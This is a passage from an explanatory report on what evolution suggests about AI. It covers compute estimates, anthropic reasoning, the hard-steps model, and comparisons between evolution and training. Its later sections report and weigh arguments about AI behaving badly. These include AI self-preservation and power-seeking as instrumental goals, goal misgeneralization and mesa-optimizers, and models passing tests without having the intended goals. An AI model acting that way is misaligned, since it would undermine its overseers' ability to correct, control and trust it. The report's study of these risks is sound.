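The calculation changes if progress depends on very rare events, such as the pairs of mutations behind the hardest logic function in a few Avida populations. If a step needs two mutations together, each with a chance of one in a billion, it will occur on average once in 10¹⁸ births. In a population of a billion, that would take about a billion generations, while in a population of 10²¹ it would happen about a thousand times every generation. Nobody knows how many steps towards intelligence were of this kind, or therefore how much smaller the population could be.

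The same is true of the other savings. They also overlap, so we can't multiply them together. For example, a world with fewer animals has fewer wasted mutations to remove. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the total saving could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, which gives the following totals.

| Starting estimate | No saving | 5 orders | 10 orders | 25 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, simple neurons | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 3 × 10³⁹ | 3 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
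| Cotra | 10⁴¹ | 10³⁶ | 10³¹ | 10¹⁶ |

### Compared with real training runs

Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train in 2022. By September 2025, the largest training run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate had used about 5 × 10²⁶. Cotra's estimate is about 14 orders of magnitude larger than that, and Shulman and Bostrom's is nearly 18. Later runs have probably used more, but even a hundredfold increase would leave most of either gap. Even simulating only the last 300,000 years of human evolution, with ten million people alive at a time and simple models of neurons, would take about 10³⁴ FLOP, 20 million times the 2025 figure.

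How long the gap would take to close depends on which trend continues. Training runs grew about 200-fold in a little over three years, and at that rate they would reach Cotra's figure in about 20 years and Shulman and Bostrom's in about 25. But much of this growth came from companies spending more, which cannot continue for long. AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP cost about a million dollars, so 10⁴¹ FLOP at the same price would cost around ten billion times the world's annual output. If growth depended only on computers becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, reaching the two figures would take about 95 and 120 years respectively.

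Saving 5 or 10 orders of magnitude would still leave the total well beyond any training run so far, but saving 25 would make it very small. The K computer could have performed 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in under an hour in 2012, and 10¹⁶ is not much more than the largest Beach simulation used. That simulation's agents made about 100 billion decisions with networks of at least 8,000 weights, which comes to at least 10¹⁵ FLOP. If a saving that large is possible, researchers already have enough computing power and lack the right design. The argument from evolutionary algorithms would then depend on engineers' ingenuity, just as the argument from problem difficulty does.

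All of these totals are for a single run, so they still have to be divided by the chance that a run succeeds.

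## What our own existence can show about how hard intelligence is to evolve

The chance that a run of evolution produces human intelligence is hard to estimate, because we know of only one run that did. Even that run isn't a fair sample, because nobody here would be asking the question if evolution had failed on Earth.

Suppose evolution produces intelligence like ours on one in ten planets with life. Everyone who thinks about the matter will live on a planet where it did. The same would be true if it did so on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, as long as the universe were large enough for it to happen somewhere. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can look at the world only from places that produced them.

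The existence of most evolved traits tells us more about how hard they are to evolve than the existence of our own intelligence does. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, uses sonar as an example. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so finding it in bats is good evidence that it isn't. It is harder to draw the same conclusion about intelligence, because we could never have found ourselves on a planet without it.

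### Two rules for reasoning about observers

Philosophers disagree about what people should infer from their own existence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some set of observers, called your reference class. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you should also treat your existence as evidence for theories on which there are more observers like you.

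Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. Everyone is told these rules, and you see that your room number is ten or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, heads and tails are equally likely until you see your room number. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1 per cent of people are if it landed tails, so finding yourself in one of those rooms makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you start by thinking tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Seeing your room number then raises the odds of heads by the same factor, so heads and tails become equally likely.

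| | Chance of heads before you see the number | Chance of heads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Sampling Assumption | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| Self-Indication Assumption | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The same reasoning applies to evolution. Suppose two cases seem equally likely at first: an easy one, where intelligence evolves on one planet in ten, and a hard one, where it evolves on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. If the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, the Self-Sampling Assumption leaves the odds unchanged, because in either case every member lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. The Self-Indication Assumption makes the easy case 10⁹⁹⁹ times as likely as the hard one, because the easy case produces 10⁹⁹⁹ times as many planets with observers. Under this assumption, the easy case would still be far more likely even if biologists had evidence that favoured the hard case by a trillion trillion to one.

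The Self-Indication Assumption might favour a middle level of difficulty, at which intelligence usually takes several billion years to evolve. It does not favour the easiest possible evolution, because only observers who see what we see count under it, and we live on an old planet and have found no sign of aliens. If intelligence evolved quickly almost everywhere, fewer observers would be in this position, since earlier civilizations might have settled the Earth before humans appeared.

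### Can existing be such strong evidence?

Many people find it hard to accept that they could settle a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. The same rule leads to stranger conclusions, because a theory could make up for any implausibility by including enough people. Shulman and Bostrom point out that anyone who gives even a tiny chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain of it. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, add that the rule would make it hard to reject a theory that every planet has an unimaginable number of copies on "other planes".

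Shulman mentions betting as one reason to accept the rule anyway. Suppose everyone in the coin-toss case bets a dollar on tails, at even odds, before seeing a room number. Together they win 1,000 dollars if the coin lands tails and lose only ten if it lands heads. A group can therefore profit by acting as if tails were likely. But the profit comes from more people betting when the coin lands tails, so it doesn't show that tails is likely.

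The Self-Sampling Assumption also has a weakness, because its answer can depend on whom you include in the reference class, and there is no agreed rule for choosing. In the coin-toss case, if you include only people who have found themselves in the first ten rooms, the room number no longer favours heads. Still, the Self-Sampling Assumption at least lets the history of life affect the answer.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

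Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the fact that an ability evolved is evidence about how easily it evolves if observers could have existed without it. The abilities of clever animals outside our ancestry meet this condition. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Our ancestors separated from those of crows about 300 million years ago, and from those of elephants about 100 million years ago.

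Octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. A crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants use tools and have some sense of number. If evolving such abilities from a simple nervous system took one-in-a-trillion luck, we would expect to find them only among our own ancestors. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that this convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar abilities, counts strongly against an extreme barrier at this stage.

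The octopus is the best of these examples, because crows and elephants inherited a vertebrate brain from ancestors they share with us. Shared ancestry also limits the evidence about goals. Rats pass the outcome-devaluation test, but rats and humans may have inherited goal-directed behaviour from the same early mammals, in which case it evolved only once.

Convergence also can't rule out a barrier that our ancestors passed before they separated from those of octopuses. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages and differ greatly in structure, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Early nerve cells may have had some equally important feature that made large brains possible much later. Even if that feature was extremely unlikely to evolve, every clever animal on Earth would have inherited it.

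There could also be a barrier between these animals and humans. Shulman and Bostrom compare the animals to chess programs, which beat people at chess but use methods that nobody can easily extend to other tasks. An octopus brain might likewise be hard for evolution to extend. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe how human language could be such a barrier. If language needed a particular combination of 40 genetic variants, each with an even chance of being present and none useful without the rest, the chance of having all 40 would be about one in a trillion.

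*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparative study that found no higher mental ability in humans that lacks some precursor in other animals. This makes a sudden leap to human intelligence less plausible. But the full combination of abilities could still be rare even if all the precursors are common, as cultural accounts of human intelligence would suggest.

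The absence of a second species with human abilities is weaker evidence than it seems that such abilities are hard to evolve. The first species to develop technology can spread over the planet and take the place that others might have filled. Humans, for example, may have helped drive the Neanderthals extinct. The first such species will therefore usually find no equals, even if others would have evolved within a few million years.

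### Why the date matters

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter looked at when humans appeared for evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve. He compared how long a planet stays habitable with the unknown time that evolution typically needs to produce intelligence. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and current estimates suggest that complex life has roughly another billion years before the brightening Sun makes the planet too hot.

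If evolution typically needed only 50 million years to produce intelligence, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. Carter also saw no reason why the time evolution needs should roughly match the lifetime of a star. He therefore thought it most likely that evolution typically needs far longer than a planet has. Most planets would then become uninhabitable before intelligence evolved, and observers would exist only on the rare ones where it happened to evolve in time.

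He proposed that the delay came from a few hard steps, evolutionary transitions so improbable that each would usually take longer than the planet's habitable lifetime, *T*. Suppose there are *n* of them and they must happen in order. Step 1 has a small, constant chance *λ*₁ of happening in any given year, step 2 has a chance *λ*₂ once step 1 is over, and so on. The chance that the steps happen in one particular set of years is then very nearly

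*λ*₁ × *λ*₂ × … × *λ*ₙ,

and this is the same for every set of years in the right order. So if we consider only planets where all the steps happened in time, their dates are like *n* marks placed at random on a line of length *T*. The marks cut the line into *n* + 1 pieces. No piece tends to be longer than another, so each has an average length of *T* / (*n* + 1). The last piece is the time left after intelligence appears.

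If evolution completed several unlikely steps in the time available, we can learn almost nothing about how hard each step was from how long it took. *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson, 1998) compares the steps to locks picked by trial and error. Suppose three locks take 10, 100 and 1,000 hours on average, and you hear only from people who opened all three within an hour. Each lock will have taken them about 15 minutes on average, whatever its difficulty, with about 15 minutes to spare.

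Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take the Earth's habitable period to be 5.2 billion years, of which about a billion remain. The probability that all *n* marks fall in the first 4.2 billion years is (4.2/5.2)ⁿ.

| Hard steps | Average time left, in billions of years | Chance of at least a billion years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 81% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 65% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 43% |
| 7 | 0.65 | 22% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 8% |
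| 20 | 0.25 | 1.4% |

Four hard steps fit best on average, but anything from one to about a dozen is reasonable. Carter first suggested one or two, because he thought the Earth would stay habitable for several billion more years. Hundreds of hard steps are practically impossible, so luck cannot have sped evolution up at every stage. Ordinary selection must account for most of the progress between a few rare events.

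The model also limits how many hard steps can be recent. If there were four, and the last one produced humans, there is less than a half per cent chance that any of the other three also fell within the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Shulman and Bostrom take this as encouraging for AI, because most of the luck probably came before there were brains. But one hard step could still be recent, and that step alone could make human intelligence very hard to evolve, since the timing doesn't limit how improbable each step was.

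### How rare does that make us?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used dates from the fossil record to estimate how improbable it was for life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence to arise. For each step, they began by treating every order of magnitude of the average waiting time as equally likely, from a few minutes to ten billion billion years. They then asked which waiting times fitted the dates, correcting for the fact that we could only have observed the steps succeeding.

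The table shows the probability, under the model, that the chance of intelligence evolving within the Earth's habitable lifetime is above a given level. The two-step version includes only the origin of life and the origin of intelligence.

| | Above 1 in 100 | Above 1 in 10¹² | Above 1 in 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, before using the dates | 42% | 66% | 94% |
| Two steps, after | 2.6% | 25% | 68% |
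| Four steps, before using the dates | 18% | 39% | 71% |
| Four steps, after | 0.03% | 1.4% | 11% |

The dates rule out very fast steps, since a step that took a billion years is unlikely to have an average wait of only 100 million. But they can't rule out extremely slow ones, because observers would see the same pattern whether a step usually takes a trillion years or a billion times longer. The weight given to slow values therefore depends on the range the researchers allowed at the start. In the four-step version, they would have had to limit average waits to about four billion years for the model to give even odds that the chance of intelligence is above one in ten. They reasonably consider that limit too strict to be realistic, but because the result depends on the range chosen, the fossils alone do not establish that intelligence is as rare as one in 10²⁴.

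Finding that a step happened twice would be much better evidence of how hard it is than finding that it happened early. Multicellular life seems to have evolved more than 40 times, so it can't be extremely improbable. But even if we discovered that complex cells existed three billion years ago, more than a billion years earlier than current evidence suggests, the average wait for them to evolve could still be over a trillion years.

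### Were the steps hard at all?

Mills and colleagues dispute the assumption that events which seem to have happened only once must have been improbable. Some may have happened several times without leaving evidence. Plants and algae descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium over a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this event was unique, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if such a small group had lived and died out early in the Earth's history, we would probably not know about it. In other cases, the first organisms to make a change may have occupied the available space and prevented others from repeating it.

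They also offer a reason for our late arrival that Carter did not consider. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the air has probably held that much reliably for only about the last 400 million years. Complex cells and animals need oxygen too, though much less. Perhaps the Earth took a long time to develop the right conditions for each transition, which then came fairly soon.

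Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of this idea. They assumed that the last two steps could not begin until oxygen rose about 800 million years ago, and their model still gave a probability of over 60 per cent to a chance below one in 10¹². Carter's formula helps to explain why. With a billion years still to go, the window for these steps would be 1.8 billion years long. Even two extremely hard steps would both be completed within the first 800 million years about a fifth of the time, so their apparently quick completion is only mild evidence that they were easy.

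In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson replied to Mills and colleagues that their account, based on changes in the oxygen level, doesn't explain why the gaps between the great transitions are roughly equal to each other and to the time the Earth has left. The hard-steps model predicts both of these similarities.

The equal spacing is less impressive than it sounds, because random marks on a line are usually quite uneven. Mills and colleagues list five popular candidates for hard steps. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the shortest is about half a billion. If the steps had fallen at random, all four gaps would be at least that shortest length only about 7 per cent of the time. Researchers have also used even spacing to decide which transitions to count as hard steps, so the spacing partly reflects their choices. Hanson's point about the time remaining is stronger, but a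 billion years left out of five is not a very close coincidence.

Mills and colleagues say that they have offered a testable alternative to hard steps, not a disproof. Others could test it, for example, by looking for oxygen in the air of distant planets. They also accept that the Earth's own changes might have been unlikely, in which case the luck would have been geological rather than biological.

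### One run or a vast number

For simulated evolution, which steps needed luck matters as much as how much luck they needed. A programmer can set the oxygen level and start with creatures that already reproduce and have neural networks. The simulation would then skip most of the steps that astronomers worry about.

| Where the Earth was lucky | What a simulation would need |
|---|---|
| Geology, the origin of life or complex cells | Nothing extra, if programmers supply these conditions |
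| The first nervous systems | Many attempts, unless the programmers' networks already have whatever mattered |
| Between animals such as crows and humans | Many attempts, or a much longer one |
| Nowhere | About one run |

If no hard step remains, one run on the scale of Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ operations might be enough. If hard steps remain and each run has a one in 10¹² chance of passing them, repeating the run until it works would take an expected 10⁵³ operations. If the chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, no conceivable computer could succeed this way.

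Letting one simulated world continue can be faster than repeating the run. Suppose there are two hard steps, each of which takes 1,000 times the length of a run on average. The chance that both happen in one run is about one in two million, so a programmer who restarts each time will need about two million runs. One who lets the same world continue will need only about 2,000 run lengths, because the first step doesn't have to happen again. Evolution on Earth had to produce intelligence before the Sun grew too bright, but a programmer has no such deadline.

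A simulated world that keeps running could still get stuck. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that an early type of nervous system might spread everywhere and prevent a better one from evolving, so the programmer would have to go back and try again. Disasters can also undo progress. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall add this possibility to Carter's model in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*. Saved copies of the world would help with both problems. If there is only one hard step, though, a longer run has no advantage over many short ones, and that step could be hard enough that both methods fail.

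Simulations have one advantage over the history of life as evidence, because experimenters exist to observe the result whether or not a run succeeds. For example, researchers could record that none of the 50 Avida populations rewarded only for the hardest logic function evolved it. Even a few runs that began with simple nervous systems and reached the abilities of a crow would give a less biased estimate of how hard that stage is than our own ancestry can.

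## What carries over from evolution to the training of AI systems

The developers of the most general AI systems train a large neural network rather than rerunning evolution. The network learns first to predict human writing and then, by reinforcement learning, to do tasks such as solving programming problems. The usual training method, gradient descent, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the network's errors, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce those errors. The history of life can help predict the results only if training resembles some part of that history, and researchers disagree about which part.

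### Two ways to compare training with biology

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues compared training to evolution and the trained network to an organism. Evolution kept adjusting brains until some of them could solve problems by themselves, and training might do the same to a network.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Byrnes (2021) prefers to compare training to one person's learning over a lifetime. In this comparison, which this report calls the lifetime mapping, engineers take the place of evolution because they write the code that determines how the network learns, much as a genome determines how a brain learns.

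| In humans | Evolution mapping | Lifetime mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Training | Engineers' design work |
| Genome | The trained weights | The program code |
| Learning within a lifetime | What the network works out while in use | Training |

Generality would come from different sources under the two mappings. Under the evolution mapping, the network itself has to develop an ability to learn, which it can use on new problems after its weights have stopped changing. Whether it develops this ability depends on the training tasks, just as some environments favour learning and others favour instinct. Under the lifetime mapping, engineers supply the general ability to learn when they design the training method. The network becomes broad because its training data are broad, and it needs more training to go far beyond them.

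Byrnes argues for the lifetime mapping partly because he expects an early general learner to need weeks or months to build up an understanding of the world from nothing. If each run takes a month, and an outer loop tests a thousand designs at once and keeps the best, each round supplies about 10 bits of information, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. Ten years of this would supply about 1,200 bits, the equivalent of 150 characters of text. That is enough to adjust a few settings in a learning method that people designed, but not to design one from scratch.

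He also thinks automated search works best for programs that run quickly but are too complicated for people to write, such as image classifiers. Learning methods, by contrast, take a long time to run but rest on a few simple principles. Even so, in 2021 John Co-Reyes and colleagues used simulated evolution to search for reinforcement-learning methods and rediscovered a standard one. But the search only filled in one formula inside a program that people had written, so people still did most of the design.

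The argument about time is weaker if a network can develop, over many short episodes, an ability to learn. DeepMind's AdA did this, and so, to some extent, did OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, which could pick up a simple task from a few examples in its input without any change to its weights. Byrnes accepted that the evolution mapping might hold for a network that gains knowledge in training and can then extend it without limit by itself. He thought this unlikely, partly because a network that has already learned a textbook's contents gains nothing from being able to learn from it.

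Ordinary text may avoid that problem. The rules of grammar are the same in every document, so a network can store them in its weights. The name of a novel's villain varies between documents but stays the same within one, so the network can predict it only by using what came earlier. David Stephens's theory predicts that animals will evolve learning under these conditions. The same conditions could explain why training on text produces both knowledge and some ability to learn.

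However, language models can be less flexible in using information stored in their weights than information in their input. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts, such as that a certain person had composed a certain piece. When asked who composed the piece, the models often could not name the composer, though they usually could if the fact was in their input.

Language models don't fit either mapping exactly. Byrnes points out that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, while the neocortex has over 100 trillion connections. At one bit per connection, the genome could specify fewer than one in 10,000 of them individually, although it could lay down many more in a regular pattern. People must therefore learn nearly everything they know. A language model's weights contain a great deal of knowledge, as an adult's brain does, but they also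 contain a way of learning from new input, which people get from evolution.

### What engineers select for

Natural selection took billions of years to produce a species that could do science, but it never selected for scientific ability. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made this point in 2018, in a debate about whether AI would improve gradually or suddenly. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Ngo, 2020) quotes his argument at length and then criticises it.

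Christiano argues that some fairly simple change might have made chimpanzees much better at building technology or accumulating culture, but that natural selection would have done little to favour it. Suppose a chimpanzee is born with a talent for teaching. Its lessons give each of the 100 animals in its group, including itself, an extra 0.1 offspring on average, but the time it spends teaching reduces its own offspring by 0.2. The group gains 9.8 offspring overall, but the teacher has 0.1 fewer. The talent will disappear unless enough of the benefit goes to the teacher's relatives, whereas an engineer who cared about the whole group would keep it.

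Engineers also try to make AI systems more useful at every stage, so Christiano expects usefulness to improve fairly steadily. He thinks humans seemed to leap ahead because evolution had been selecting for other things until culture became advantageous. If he is right, human intelligence is easier for engineers to produce than its rarity in nature suggests.

Ngo, an AI researcher, thought there was only a 50 per cent chance that some simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. He offered three explanations for why other species lack advanced cultural skills, and roughly estimated how likely each was to be the most important.

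| Why other species lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's probability |
|---|---|
| The skills would not be very useful to them | 40% |
| The skills would be useful, but selection does not directly favour them | 45% |
| The skills are too complex for them to acquire | 15% |

Christiano's argument fits best with the explanation that selection did not favour useful cultural skills. But animals have evolved other kinds of altruism, often starting with help for relatives, and it is unclear why teaching could not have started the same way. Ngo also notes that small gains in copying accuracy can greatly increase how useful culture is, so culture could have become useful rather suddenly once other abilities had improved. Something similar might happen in AI even if engineers were always looking for improvements.

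Engineers can also miss simple improvements. Many researchers lost interest in neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the networks' limitations. Ngo estimated only a 30 per cent chance that engineers would continually pursue all the simple changes that would make AI much more powerful. He suspected that someone who had never seen a cultural species would not have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from culture.

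Engineers may also be unable to measure what they want. They can score a network on predicting the next word or passing a software test, but not on general usefulness, so they train on what they can measure and hope that the skills carry over. Christiano's argument therefore applies better to a company's choice among finished systems than to the training process, because a company can reject a model that customers find useless, while gradient descent adjusts a network only according to its training score.

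### Special environments or many tasks

Better engineers might not help if general intelligence develops only in unusual environments. *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (Ngo, 2020) contrasts two hypotheses. The *easy paths* hypothesis holds that many environments would lead a sufficiently powerful network to general intelligence through small, steady improvements. The *hard paths* hypothesis holds that such environments are rare, and that most networks would get stuck with narrow skills.

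The history of AI somewhat supports the hard paths hypothesis. Researchers once thought that chess required general intelligence, but programs mastered chess, Go and StarCraft without it. Large networks can even memorize a set of random answers. Training on more tasks helps, but Ngo doubts that developers could ever train a system on everything they want it to do.

Human intelligence may also have depended on many conditions at once. Ngo lists large groups, cooked meat, coordinated hunting, long childhoods, teaching, dexterous fingers and the ability to make many sounds, among others. If they all mattered, building an environment that combines them could be very hard. To judge this, he imagines giving an animal species as many neurons as a human has, with no extra weight or energy use, and letting its brain evolve for a hundred million years while its body stays the same. He expects most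 species would gain new narrow skills but not advanced mathematics.

Nobody can test Ngo's guess on animals, but one simulation comes close to testing part of it. When Heesom-Green and colleagues let larger networks use no more energy than smaller ones, the networks grew, but the agents still only looked for food of the right colour. This result supports the guess a little, though the simulated world was far simpler than any animal's.

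Training on many tasks could still produce general ability if it makes narrow solutions impractical. In AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo argues that a system in a narrow domain can memorise rules of thumb, but varied environments, long tasks or scarce data require it to make more use of what it has learned. For example, a network could memorise the sum of every pair of numbers below 100, because there are only 10,000 pairs. Numbers below a million form a trillion pairs, so a network of limited size would do better to learn how to add.

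On this view, there is no sharp line between memorising and understanding. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had described GPT-3 as a shallow memoriser of patterns. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo disagrees, arguing that a system has to understand patterns at a more abstract level to memorise more and more of them, and that if the patterns come from the real world, it gradually builds a model of that world.

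In the discussion below his essay on environments, Ngo also accepted that GPT-3 was some evidence that they matter less than he had thought. But human writing is a very unusual environment to start from. As Byrnes observes, early humans had no reason to share ideas if nobody was listening, and no reason to listen if nobody was sharing. A network trained on text doesn't face this problem, because people have already solved it and written down the results. The success of language models is therefore good evidence that an environment full of human ideas is enough to produce broad ability, but much weaker evidence that an environment without those ideas would be enough.

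### Goals that differ from the score

An outer loop can produce a capable agent that pursues something other than what the loop selected for. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network a *mesa-optimizer* if it searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own. In their example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze where all the doors are red. It might learn to pursue doors or to pursue red things, and it would score the same in training either way. The difference would appear only in a different kind of maze, such as one with blue doors and red windows.

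In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues found a similar result in a video game. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. This shows that an agent can learn something other than what its designers rewarded, but the agent may have had only a habit of running right, not a goal of reaching the end. An outcome-devaluation test could distinguish a habit from a goal.

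Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used humans as his main example in a 2022 essay. Selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people use contraception and seldom think about how many copies of their genes they will leave. They eat because they are hungry and have sex because they enjoy it. These desires served reproduction well enough until human abilities grew and people found ways to satisfy them without having children. Soares expects AI systems to go through a similar change, which he calls the *sharp left turn*. Their abilities would suddenly extend to many new areas, while the good behaviour they had learned in training would not carry over.

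Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. The changes a brain undergoes during life are lost at death unless someone else has learned from them. A brain that adjusts itself once a second would make about a billion adjustments in a thirty-year generation, and none of them would enter the genome. Once people could pass on much of what they learned, knowledge built up far faster than before. Gradient descent keeps its adjustments from the start, so AI training has no comparable loss of learning for a breakthrough to fix.

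This is a strong reply to the claim that AI must repeat the human leap. It applies less well to what a model works out during use, since that is usually lost when the session ends. If many models could save and share these discoveries, their abilities might still grow quickly. Pope accepts that AI progress could speed up in other ways, such as by AI helping with AI research, but we can infer little from the human example about how quickly that would happen.

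He also objects to treating people today as ancient humans whom evolution trained in one environment and then released into another. A person who grows up with ice cream has a brain that learned from different experiences, so he thinks a better comparison is two networks trained on different data. That is right about learned tastes, but ancient and modern humans both inherited a liking for sugar. Selection shaped this liking because it helped their ancestors reproduce, but it is not a desire to reproduce. This is to be expected, because in simulations by Singh and colleagues, the reward that led to the highest fitness was not fitness itself.

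The human case is less helpful for judging how far AI goals would drift. Our ancestors could not have had the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so training could in principle give it the intended goal directly. But a model that understands what its trainers want could also behave well during tests for reasons other than having that goal. Byrnes expects that giving an AI system the right goals would be very difficult under either mapping, and says he has no idea which mapping would make it easier to build a safe system.

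### Would a system that never evolved seek power?

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that AI systems need not want to dominate anyone. Natural selection gave people a drive for dominance because it helped their ancestors, and AI systems have no such ancestors. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, review the main replies to this argument.

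Stephen Omohundro and others reply that a system could seek power without an evolved drive for it. Staying switched on and gaining resources would help with nearly any goal, so a capable planner might pursue both as a means to something else. This argument applies only to systems that choose actions for their expected outcomes. A system that acted purely from habit, however skilled, would not start protecting itself for this reason.

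Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems. The systems differ, some do better than others, and developers copy features of successful ones into later ones. These are the minimum conditions for natural selection. Hendrycks expects it to favour selfish AI systems, as it usually favours selfish behaviour in nature.

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development may meet these minimum conditions, but they do not think selfishness follows. They regard selection as a matter of degree, and AI development differs from typical natural selection in several ways. Companies borrow ideas freely from their competitors, whereas animals inherit mostly from their parents. Engineers can replace a whole design at once instead of making the small changes usual in evolution. Most importantly, engineers can partly foresee what a change will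 do and choose the results they like. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI development to domestication, in which people can breed for docility even if the selection is ruthless. They think AI systems that reproduced without human control would be a grave danger, because blind selection would then apply.

Domestication is a better comparison for AI training than evolution in the wild, as long as people remain in control. But breeders get whatever improves the trait they measure, which may not be the trait they want. For example, Robert Tryon bred rats to run mazes with fewer errors, and the rats he got were keener on food and less afraid of the equipment. Developers who keep the systems that seem most obedient in tests could likewise get systems that are good at tests rather than obedient.

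Zador and LeCun's argument also has a gap, because the lack of an evolutionary past does not by itself rule out dangerous behaviour. This gap matters more for language models, which did not evolve but learn from the writing of people who did. Much of that writing is about ambition, fear and revenge, and a model can learn to imitate the behaviour it describes without inheriting any drive for it.

### How the mappings fit the record

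The two mappings suggest very different amounts of computation. Cotra treated them as separate hypotheses, with an evolution anchor of 10⁴¹ FLOP and a lifetime anchor. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 years. Training Google's PaLM, which could answer questions, write code and explain jokes in 2022, took about two and a half times as much. Broad ability therefore appeared with roughly the computation of a human lifetime, 16 or 17 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

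This doesn't prove that a lifetime's worth of computation is enough for everything humans can do. Cotra's main estimates for a system that could transform the economy scale up existing kinds of network, and their medians range from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. Language models also learn from far more text than people do. Someone who hears ten million words a year will have heard 200 million by age 20. PaLM was trained on 780 billion words and parts of words, several thousand times as many. Evolution seems to have equipped the brain to learn from less language, although children also learn from seeing and handling things.

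Evolution might also have had an advantage on long tasks. Cotra points out that natural selection may have shaped some human abilities according to results that took years to appear. In her model, the computation for training is proportional to how long a system has to act before it gets useful feedback, so waiting a year instead of a minute would increase it about 500,000 times. She considered feedback times from a second to several years plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

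Developers have avoided much of that increase by training on shorter tasks whose skills partly carry over to longer ones. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale*, a 2025 essay from an AI safety organisation, extrapolates the trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. If the trend continued, within three years systems would be able to do half of the tasks that take a professional a month. This projection applies only to self-contained tasks whose results are easy to check. Success half the time is also less useful for longer projects, because a project with four such tasks in a row would succeed only about 6 per cent of the time if the outcomes were independent.

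The restriction to easily checked tasks is also a likely reason that AI systems have uneven abilities. During training, software can check millions of mathematical answers or test millions of programs, but nobody can score millions of attempts to manage a team or choose a research topic. Just as animals are good at what their ancestors needed, AI systems should be best at what appears often in their training text or is easy to score, which need not be what people find easy. A model that solves hard programming problems can therefore be poor at something a new employee would learn in a week.

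Ngo suggested that environments might become the main obstacle to progress. If they were, better ones should speed it up. Redwood Research mostly dismisses the argument that improved reinforcement learning environments will push progress above its trend, and expects progress to stay fairly steady. But a steady trend does not show that environments are unimportant, because companies have been improving them all along, and progress might have been slower if they had not.

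### Which lessons depend on the mapping

Some lessons from biology apply whether AI training is more like evolution or more like a lifetime of learning, while others apply only if it is more like evolution.

| Lesson | If training is like evolution | If training is like a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Matter can produce general intelligence | Holds | Holds |
| Varied tasks favour general methods | Holds | Holds |
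| Goals can differ from what the outer loop rewards | Holds | Holds, but the human example is how people's goals differ from what their brains reward |
| Abilities may leap ahead once learning inside the network takes off | Plausible | Has little support |
| General AI may need as much computation as evolution | Possible, without large savings | Does not follow |

The lesson that varied tasks produce better learners has the best direct evidence, because experiments support it as well as human history. Fruit flies evolved better learning when the safe fruit kept changing, and the AI agent AdA became more adaptable when it trained on more tasks. Experiments with evolved rewards and trained agents also show that a system's goals can differ from the score it was selected or trained to maximize, but they don't show how large the difference would be in a carefully trained system.

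The evidence so far is strongest against the idea that training must repeat evolution's work, although a developer who wanted to avoid relying on human writing would again face many of evolution's problems.
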